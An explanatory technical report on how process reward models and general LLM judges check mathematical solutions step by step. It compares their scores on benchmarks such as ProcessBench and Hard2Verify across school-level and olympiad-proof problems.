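# Do process verifiers trained on school-level maths work on frontier proofs, and why do general LLM judges now beat them?

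## What process verifiers and LLM judges are, and how they are scored

A process verifier is a model that checks a mathematical solution step by step and marks which steps are correct. Researchers build them because large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, now write far more mathematics than people have time to check. A verifier can pick the best of many attempted solutions or supply the reward when developers train a model to solve problems. The best-known process verifiers were trained on school and competition problems with short answers. They score much lower on olympiad proofs, where a large general-purpose LLM given only written instructions to check the proof tends to do better.

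It is too simple to say that specialist verifiers fail where general models succeed. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the early process verifiers did not beat the best general models even on easy problems. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small verifier trained on proofs beat one commercial general model, Claude Sonnet 5, on a test made in the same way as the training data. The verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of the proofs, compared with 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 5, the best general model tested.

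### Right answers and sound arguments

When a problem has a short answer, the easiest check is to compare the final line with the known result. However, a match does not show that the reasoning is sound. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method fails for almost every other fraction.

Language models also make mistakes of this kind, and make them more often on harder problems. ProcessBench is a collection of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, in which experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest flawed step. Zheng and colleagues sampled 200 solutions with correct final answers from the easiest of four problem sets and 500 from each of the others. The experts found a flawed step in 7 of the 200, and in 259 of the 500 from the hardest set. Those models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current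 systems, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the sample.

| Level | Typical source | What a program can match | Right-answer solutions with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | GSM8K | A short number | 3.5% |
| High-school competition | MATH | A short answer | 18.8% |
| Olympiad, with answers | OlympiadBench | A short answer | 32.2% |
| Olympiad, mostly with answers | Omni-MATH | Usually a short answer | 51.8% |
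| Olympiad proofs | International and national olympiads | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Research proofs | Open problems | Nothing | Not applicable |

"School-level maths" here means GSM8K and MATH, the two sets that supplied most of the early training data.

A proof cannot be graded by matching its final answer, because a problem that begins "Show that" already states the conclusion, and valid and invalid proofs can end on the same line. A proof is correct when every step follows from the ones before it, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out. Popular tests of mathematical ability long did not check this. The AIME, an American contest, accepts only numerical answers, so high scores on it did not show whether a model could write a proof. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore had human experts grade full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA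 Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Lean, a proof assistant, can check proofs exactly and mechanically, but someone must first translate the prose into a formal language, which takes expert effort.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier" for recent olympiad problems with solutions by the strongest models of the day. Research proofs lie beyond that, and open problems lack the official solutions that Pandit and colleagues gave their human annotators for reference. AI systems now produce proofs of long-standing open problems, so the top level of the table is no longer hypothetical. Even below that level, human labels become less reliable as problems get harder. Among the flawed ProcessBench solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error in 66.7% of those from GSM8K and 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH.

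### How a process reward model scores a solution

The usual process verifier is a process reward model, or PRM: a model trained on step labels to output a score for each step. Developers take an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and fit a small layer that outputs a single number. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, describe the result as a function. Write $q$ for the problem, $z_1, z_2, \dots$ for the steps of the solution and $\phi$ for the model's adjustable parameters. After step $t$ the output is

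$$p_t = R_\phi(q, z_1, \dots, z_t), \qquad 0 \le p_t \le 1,$$

which serves as the probability that step $t$ is correct. The score for step 3 depends on the problem and on steps 1 to 3, and on nothing later. One pass of the model over the whole solution yields all the scores. No written reasoning accompanies them, so whatever checking takes place has to fit into the fixed amount of computation in that pass.

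Training needs solutions whose steps already carry labels, $y_t = 1$ for a correct step and $y_t = 0$ for an incorrect one. Developers then adjust $\phi$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss. In the form that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, give, before averaging over the dataset, it comes to

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\big].$$

For any one step, only one of the two terms is non-zero. With natural logarithms, a correct step with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and the same step with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. Confident errors therefore cost the most. (Song and colleagues print the sum without its minus sign, a slip, since minimising that version would push the scores the wrong way.)

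To turn a probability into a verdict, the user sets a threshold and counts every step above it as correct. Zhao and colleagues use 0.5. For two PRMs whose scores have no built-in cutoff, Zheng and colleagues took the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and kept it for the olympiad problems. Pandit and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 solutions from their own test and report that PRM performance can vary considerably with the threshold. A PRM's low score on hard problems can therefore come partly from a threshold that suits easier ones.

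Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them. If each $p_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the entire solution is correct. Their training data fits this interpretation because the labels stop at the first error, so the model never trains on later steps. The other common rule takes the minimum step score, on the principle that an argument is only as good as its weakest step.

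The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has ten steps, each scored 0.95, and another has three steps scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80. The short solution ranks higher by product (0.78 against 0.60), but the long one ranks higher by minimum (0.95 against 0.80). Lightman and colleagues note this bias of the product against long solutions. It hardly mattered on MATH, where their PRM chose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem and the chosen answer was right for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. But the bias grows with the number of steps, and olympiad solutions tend to have more steps.

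An outcome reward model is simpler than a PRM. It gives one score to the complete solution and usually learns from whether the final answer was right. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that an outcome reward is zero until the last word of the solution, while a step-level reward arrives at the end of each step. Researchers hoped the extra detail from PRMs would show a model where a solution went wrong.

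### Where the step labels come from

Human annotators are one source of step labels. PRM800K, a dataset released by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and annotators marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. In the later phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, annotators stopped at the first negative step. For scoring, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct.

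The researchers looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong. The PRM had misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was more informative than labelling obvious blunders. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly, although about 73% of the individual steps are correct. Annotators had to pass a 30-question screening test by agreeing with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time.

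People did the labelling, but the final answer also played a part. It determined which solutions counted as wrong, and the annotators could see it while they worked. Anyone repeating the exercise with proofs has no final answer to use, and needs annotators who can follow olympiad mathematics.

Rollouts are the other source, and they need no annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label a step by having a language model, the "completer", continue the solution from that step $N$ times. If the continuations end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the known right answer is $a^*$, there are two ways to compute the label. The hard version is

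$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the soft version is the success rate,

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

If two of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained on the hard labels. Their training data had about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

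To check such labels, they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time at $N = 4$, and less often when they raised $N$ further. More samples can hurt because they give a flawed step more chances to be labelled "correct". If the completer recovers from a flawed step and reaches the right answer one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, with four continuations and 57% with eight. A rollout label measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, which is not the same as whether the step is valid. The formula also requires a final answer $a^*$ to compare against, so it can't be used to label steps in a proof.

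### Generative verifiers and general LLM judges

A PRM in the strict sense outputs only scores. A generative verifier is also trained to check solutions, but it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained one on grade-school problems. The model writes a critique of the solution and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". Because each critique can make different mistakes, the researchers sample 32 critiques and average their scores.

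An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how writing out the reasoning can help a verifier. The problem is to find how much Tim saves when he cancels a \$60 cable package and buys Netflix for \$10 plus two other services at \$10 each, with 20% off for taking the two together. The solution under test leaves out one of the two services, pricing the pair at \$10 × 80% = \$8 and giving a saving of \$42. The pair actually costs \$16, so Tim saves \$34. A verifier trained to output only a score gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the \$16, flagged the conflict, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues picked the example to make their point, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how often it helps.

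Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to single steps. In the notation above, their model first writes a rationale $v_t$ for step $t$, and the score is then

$$p_t = P_\phi(\text{Yes} \mid q, z_1, \dots, z_t, v_1, \dots, v_t).$$

The rationales are the only new addition, but they let the verifier use extra computing time to write a longer check or several checks. In this case, it can also write and run a short program to test a calculation. A scoring PRM, by contrast, gives the same score if it reads the same text again.

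A general LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with no training for the task. It is given the task in a prompt, whereas the other two learn it from labels. Zheng and colleagues, who call such models critics, instruct them to return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. Pandit and colleagues have the judge explain its view of each step and then list yes or no verdicts, counting any step that rests on an earlier error as wrong. Many of the strongest judges are reasoning models, which their developers trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering.

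Generative verifiers and judges can produce output in the same form. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained small verifiers that read a theorem with numbered steps, write out reasoning, label every step and give an overall verdict. For reference, they gave the same instructions to commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ from the verifiers in training and size. Size differences complicate most comparisons in this field. The PRMs in ProcessBench had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while the best open judge there had 32 billion. When a judge outscores a PRM, its advantage might come from its size, its written reasoning or its broader training, and the score alone doesn't show which.

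### Measuring a verifier

Pandit and colleagues score verifiers on three tasks: labelling each step as correct or incorrect; judging the whole solution, which is correct only if every step is; and first-error identification, which means naming the first incorrect step or saying that there is none. ProcessBench uses only first-error identification, because it is debatable whether steps after an error should count as correct. If step 2 states that $x = 2$ when in fact $x = 3$, the algebra in step 3 may be flawless but rely on the wrong value.

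On each task there are two ways to fail, and plain accuracy hides which one occurred. In a test with 42 sound solutions and 158 flawed ones, a verifier that rejects everything is right 79% of the time and useless. So researchers report two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct steps or solutions that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed ones that it rejects. "Positive" always means correct here, though some papers use the opposite convention. Two averages combine the rates:

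$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}\cdot\text{TNR}}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary mean of the two numbers, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller one. Zheng and colleagues call balanced F1 "F1", although the usual F1 score in machine learning combines precision and recall.

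A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 50%, which sounds middling, but its balanced F1 is 0.

Llama-3.3-70B, a general model from Meta, came very close to this in practice when Pandit and colleagues prompted it to find the first error in olympiad solutions. They report a TPR of 97.62% and a TNR of 1.27%, which fits 41 of 42 sound solutions accepted and 2 of 158 flawed ones caught. These rates give a balanced accuracy of 49.44 and a balanced F1 of 2.50. On the same task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.46 on both measures. Its balanced accuracy was only three points higher than Llama's, but it judged very differently, accepting about half of the sound solutions and locating about half of the errors.

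In first-error identification, a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution only if it also identifies the step with the first error. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as chance level for both balanced accuracy and balanced F1, which is fair for a yes-or-no verdict but too high for this task. A guesser that accepts or rejects a nine-step solution by coin toss, and picks a step at random when it rejects, would have a TPR of 50% and a TNR of about 5.6%. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 28 and a balanced F1 of 10. A balanced F1 of 37 is therefore well above chance, though still poor.

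Before these tests existed, researchers mostly judged a verifier by best-of-N selection. They sampled N solutions to each problem, kept the one the verifier rated highest, and counted how often its final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used this method. Zheng and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the model that wrote the candidates. The method also gives a verifier credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Proofs have no final answer to check, so best-of-N selection needs a grade for each candidate. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report the share of selected proofs that graders had marked as correct.

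## From easy to harder problems that still have checkable answers

The first evidence on whether a process verifier works beyond its training problems came from best-of-N selection and was encouraging. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM, whose step labels all came from MATH problems, on recent exam questions. These came from Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which American pupils take for university credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two high-school contests. The exams appeared after OpenAI had compiled the underlying model's training text, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them.

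For each question, a generator wrote 100 solutions and the PRM picked one. Its pick had the right final answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. (The text mentions 224 questions, but the counts for the separate exams add up to 234, and the percentages fit the larger number.) The PRM led on every exam, even chemistry, where it scored 80.0% against 71.7% for majority voting. All three methods did worst on the AMC, where the PRM beat the outcome model by 53.2% to 49.1%, a difference of three or four questions out of 84. Lightman and colleagues concluded only that the PRM tolerates a "modest" shift away from its training data.

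They also had a reason to expect step labels to help on hard problems. Most sampled solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so labelling a whole solution "wrong" gives a model very little information, while a label that locates the mistake is still informative.

### Training on easy levels and testing on hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the jump in difficulty on the MATH dataset, whose problems range from level 1 to level 5. They trained a solution generator and a reward model on levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, and used only the questions from levels 4 and 5, which they treated as hard. They meant the hard levels to stand in for problems that people cannot yet solve, such as the Millennium Prize Problems. They assumed that checking is easier than solving, so they expected a verifier's skill to carry over to hard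 problems better than a solver's.

The models were versions of Llemma, an open mathematical model, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. For selection, the researchers mostly used weighted voting. If solution $i$ ends in answer $a_i$ and the reward model gives it the score $s_i$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i .$$

Weighted voting becomes majority voting when every $s_i$ is 1. It beat majority voting by a wider margin on the hard levels than on the easy levels. With 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter system answered 52.5% of a 500-problem test correctly. Generators of that size, also trained on easy problems, had scored at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 samples.

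This is evidence that a verifier can be useful on problems harder than those it was trained on. But weighted voting adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions that share an answer, and proofs of the same statement can't be grouped that way. That leaves only best-of-N selection for proofs, which worked less well here.

Reinforcement learning produced only a small gain on hard problems. Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter generator on questions from all five levels, with the PRM as the only source of reward on the hard ones. Accuracy on the hard levels rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. The published percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems, so the model went from solving 32 of them to solving 39. A comparison model, trained only on easy questions and rewarded for matching their final answers, solved 37. Accuracy on the easy problems rose far more, from 28.2% to 45.4%.

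With a different training dataset, Sun and colleagues reached a best overall score of 34.0% in two ways, one of which used no hard questions. The previous best, from a model trained on all levels, was one point lower.

Sun and colleagues' "hard" problems were also far from proofs. A level 5 problem comes from the same collection as a level 1 problem and has the same kind of short answer. They judged their reward models by the final answers the models helped to produce, and say that accuracy on individual steps was not their main measure. A verifier could do well on this test by recognising answers that look right.

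### What ProcessBench measured

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, tests checking directly by measuring how well a model finds the first error in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions, 400 to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A step counts as flawed if it miscalculates, makes an invalid deduction, misuses a concept or lacks a necessary justification.

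For example, one problem asks for a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get $\cos 208^\circ$. It then claims that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which has the wrong sign, and ends with $n = 28$ instead of 152. Every line after the false identity follows from the line before, so a verifier has to catch that one claim. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, caught it by trying $\theta = 30^\circ$ and finding that the two sides differ.

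Models split their solutions into paragraphs differently, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redo the paragraph breaks to make the steps comparable. The annotators could consult a reference solution. If the first three disagreed about a model's solution, the researchers brought in one or two more, and they discarded the solution unless three annotators agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the hardest cases to judge.

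The scores below are balanced F1, with the average over the four subsets first. The first three models are PRMs and the other five are general LLM judges.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
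| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every model scored lower on the olympiad subsets than on GSM8K, but by very different amounts. Skywork-PRM-7B's score on Omni-MATH was less than a third of its GSM8K score. The fraction was about two thirds for GPT-4o and almost nine tenths for o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model.

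The two weakest PRMs in the table failed in different ways. On Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B mostly accepted solutions, whether or not they were sound. It accepted 73.0% of the sound solutions but located only 14.2% of the errors. Skywork-PRM-7B reported many errors, usually in the wrong place. It accepted only 41.9% of the sound solutions and located 14.0% of the errors.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the Skywork model with the best possible threshold for each subset. Its scores rose only to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and 23.1 on Omni-MATH, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the poor results.

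Longer solutions explain a little more of the fall. A verifier accepts a sound solution only if it accepts every step, and sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 82.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions. If its mistakes on different steps were independent, it accepted about 96.4% of correct steps, and at that rate it would accept about 73% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. It accepted 31.9%, so most of the fall must come from worse judgement of individual steps.

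The best early PRM already trailed o1-mini on easy problems, by 22.4 points on GSM8K and 35.3 on MATH, and the gap widened on hard problems.

Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K's human labels, leaving out any problem that also appeared in ProcessBench. This simple PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, averaged 56.5, over 14 points above the best earlier PRM. All its labelled problems came from MATH, yet it scored 50.7 on OlympiadBench, close to GPT-4o's 51.4 and more than twice the Skywork model's 22.9. So training on school-level problems does not by itself make a verifier fail on olympiad problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute the earlier PRMs' weaker results to the rollout labels used to train many of them.

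The comparison favours the judges partly because they are larger. Before its PRM training, the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 19.9 when prompted as a judge, so training on step labels helped greatly at that size.

The other is that each open judge answered eight times and the researchers took the majority verdict. When QwQ-32B-Preview answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, the average of its four scores fell from 71.5 to 49.1, below the simple PRM's average. But GPT-4o and o1-mini beat that PRM with only one attempt each.

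### How large the dedicated models' lead was

In January 2025, much of the same Alibaba team released stronger PRMs. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained them on solutions where rollouts and an LLM judge agreed on where the error was. The 72-billion-parameter version, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averaged 78.3 on ProcessBench. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.5, higher than QwQ-32B-Preview, which has more than four times as many parameters.

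The next table gives the larger PRM's lead over each judge in points of balanced F1. A minus sign means the judge was ahead.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 21.2 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.1 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 17.0 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | −0.7 | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
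| o1-mini | −5.9 | −8.3 | −12.9 | −11.3 | −9.6 |

Dedicated PRMs did once score higher than GPT-4o, the open general models and one preview of a reasoning model. It is therefore right to say that general judges have overtaken PRMs if this means ordinary chat models of the GPT-4o generation. But o1-mini, the best reasoning model in the comparison, was ahead from the start, since its higher score had appeared with ProcessBench a month earlier.

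The PRM also compared better with QwQ-32B-Preview on harder problems. It was slightly behind on GSM8K but 16.5 points ahead on OlympiadBench, the opposite of what one would expect if PRMs only worked on school mathematics. Against o1-mini, though, the PRM trailed by more on the olympiad subsets than on the easy ones.

Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. These are the closest thing in the benchmark to a bad proof, because the final answer doesn't reveal the error. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located the error in 13.7% of these cases from OlympiadBench and 14.7% of those from Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located it in 62.7% and 64.5%, close to its rates on all flawed solutions in those subsets (67.9% and 64.8%). A correct final answer therefore made errors only slightly harder for the larger model to locate,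 though it still missed more than a third of them.

All these scores are out of date. The models are from 2024 and January 2025, and the judges have had many successors. A dedicated verifier with only 4 billion parameters has since matched frontier judges on ProcessBench, so the benchmark no longer shows a clear advantage for either dedicated verifiers or general judges.

### An attempt to repair the fall

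*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that PRMs struggle on new material for two reasons. The questions differ from those in training, and so do the steps, because each model solves problems differently. On a puzzle about five numbers added in pairs, for instance, a large model set up equations, while a small one tried cases and got it wrong. A PRM trained on one style may misjudge the other.

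Their system, RetrievalPRM, looks up similar questions and steps before it scores a step. It converts the question to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest questions in a store of labelled solutions, and puts them in the prompt. It then searches the solutions to those questions for steps like the one it has to judge. Searching in this order avoids false matches, such as matching a step where $p$ is a prime number with one where $p$ is a probability.

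RetrievalPRM, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 59.9 for the same model trained without retrieval. With retrieval, it beat GPT-4o but lost to QwQ-32B-Preview. Zhu and colleagues report that it surpassed every open PRM they compared it with, but they did not include Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is the same size and had scored 73.5.

They also point out that its lead over other PRMs grew with difficulty. However, the fairer comparison is with their own model without retrieval, and there the pattern is different:

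| RetrievalPRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| With retrieval | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Gain | 9.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

Retrieval helped most on GSM8K, the easiest subset, probably because the model was trained only on MATH problems, while its store of examples also included GSM8K solutions. The gains were smaller on the olympiad problems, for which the store had nothing from the same source. Even with retrieval, scores fell from 74.6 on the easiest subset to 57.3 on the hardest. Zhu and colleagues concede that their store is small and that two questions can be worded alike but need different mathematics. Extending the method to proofs would require a store of proofs with labelled steps, which was already lacking.

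### Tests with planted errors

ProcessBench contains mistakes that models made on their own, while two later benchmarks use planted ones, which lets researchers compare kinds of error. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert specified types of fault into correct solutions from PRM800K, mostly false statements, contradictions, missing conditions and redundant steps. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92% of the changes correct. People scored 83.8 overall, on a measure that combines performance on correct and faulty steps.

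The best models scored far below that, within two points of each other. Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini both scored 68.8, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 68.2 and GPT-4o 66.8. To save money, o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 cases, so its lead over the PRM means very little.

The PRM's ranking depended on the type of error. It had the highest score of any model on soundness, which covers false and contradictory statements, with 73.9 against 72.1 for o1-mini. It fell behind on simplicity, which covers redundant and circular steps, with 54.6 against 66.2 for Gemini. A redundant step can be true, and a PRM that learned to accept true steps was not trained to reject it. Part of the judges' lead therefore came from following an instruction that the PRM was not given. The problems came from MATH, which suits PRMs.

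Song and colleagues found that some of the other PRMs were strongly biased towards accepting steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps and rejected only 21.2% of faulty ones.

Li, Yu and colleagues' *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (2025) contains 2,995 flawed solutions to problems that go up to olympiad level. It sorts errors by the kind of reasoning in which they occur, such as restating the problem, splitting it into parts or drawing a conclusion. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored 68.0 overall. GPT-4o beat its 7-billion-parameter version on eight of the ten error types that involve restating the problem, splitting it, gathering information or checking earlier work. But GPT-4o had also written the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the judges, had screened the cases and removed those it found unsuitable, so both were partly judging their own work. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini,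 which had neither role, also outscored the PRM on most of the ten types.

PRMBench also helps explain why PRMs did well in the early selection results but badly on ProcessBench. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem, ranked them by how often they chose correctly, and compared that with their ranking on error detection. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 at finding errors, near the bottom of the benchmark, but chose correctly 74.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 and chose correctly 73.4% of the time. All seven PRMs were within 2.4 points of each other at selection, so their order may be mostly chance. Even so, a verifier that misses most faulty steps can pick right answers about as often as one that finds many more of them.

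## Step-by-step verification of olympiad proofs

About nine tenths of the questions in ProcessBench have an answer that a program can match, so good scores there are weak evidence that a verifier works on proofs. Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025, and published it at ACL 2026, to test verifiers mainly on proofs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM on ProcessBench, scored 78.3 there at finding the first error in a solution, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5, a general reasoning model, scored 69.7 on Hard2Verify.

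### Problems, solutions and labels

All 80 problems became public in 2024 or 2025. Thirty-nine come from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), from which each year's six contest problems are chosen. Twelve come from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and the rest come from the 2025 IMO and six other olympiads. Pandit and colleagues left out any problem that needs a picture.

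GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of the time, each wrote one solution to every problem. They had no web search or code, and the prompt asked for a rigorous proof in separate steps. The researchers then removed broken outputs and solutions that packed everything into a few long steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, where having memorised a final answer doesn't help a verifier. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the models made every mistake themselves.

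Labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions for reference and could use software, including language models. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

Under the grading rules, a step counts as correct only if it follows from earlier correct steps and meets the conditions of any theorem it uses. In the example from the annotators' instructions, step 1 gives 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Step 2 counts as incorrect, even though its addition is right, because it starts from a false result.

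Proofs that skip a case needed a special rule because no written line contains the mistake. Annotators marked the step that claims the conclusion as incorrect. For instance, if a proof claims a result for all positive numbers but only deals with whole numbers, the claim is the incorrect step. To catch such an error, a verifier has to detect that a case is missing.

Under these rules, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps (58%) were correct. Based on the published rates, only 42 of the 200 solutions (21%) were correct from start to finish. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were sound throughout. Solutions typically began well and went wrong after a few steps.

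### The three tasks

Hard2Verify scores verifiers on labelling each step, judging the whole solution and finding the first error. Judging the whole solution is the most lenient task, because a verifier that rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason still gets full credit.

For first-error identification, judges get a separate prompt, while a PRM's answer is the first step that scores below its threshold.

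This is the fairest task for comparing PRMs with judges. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 incorrect steps, of which 158 are first errors and 622, about four fifths, come after an earlier mistake. The prompt tells judges to reject steps that rest on an error, but PRMs receive no such instruction. A PRM that judges each later step on its own merits can therefore lose many points when the task is to label every step.

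### How judges and PRMs scored

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 general judges and six PRMs. The table gives balanced F1 for some of them. "Chat" marks general models that answer without a long chain of thought.

| Model | Type | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Reasoning | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
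| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Reasoning | 64.0 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Chat | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | 22.8 | 44.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Chat | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
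| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | PRM | 22.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | PRM | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 |

The best reasoning models are far better than every PRM at finding the first error. GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as the best PRM. It had written 71 of the solutions, but Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had written none, also beat that PRM by more than 13 points.

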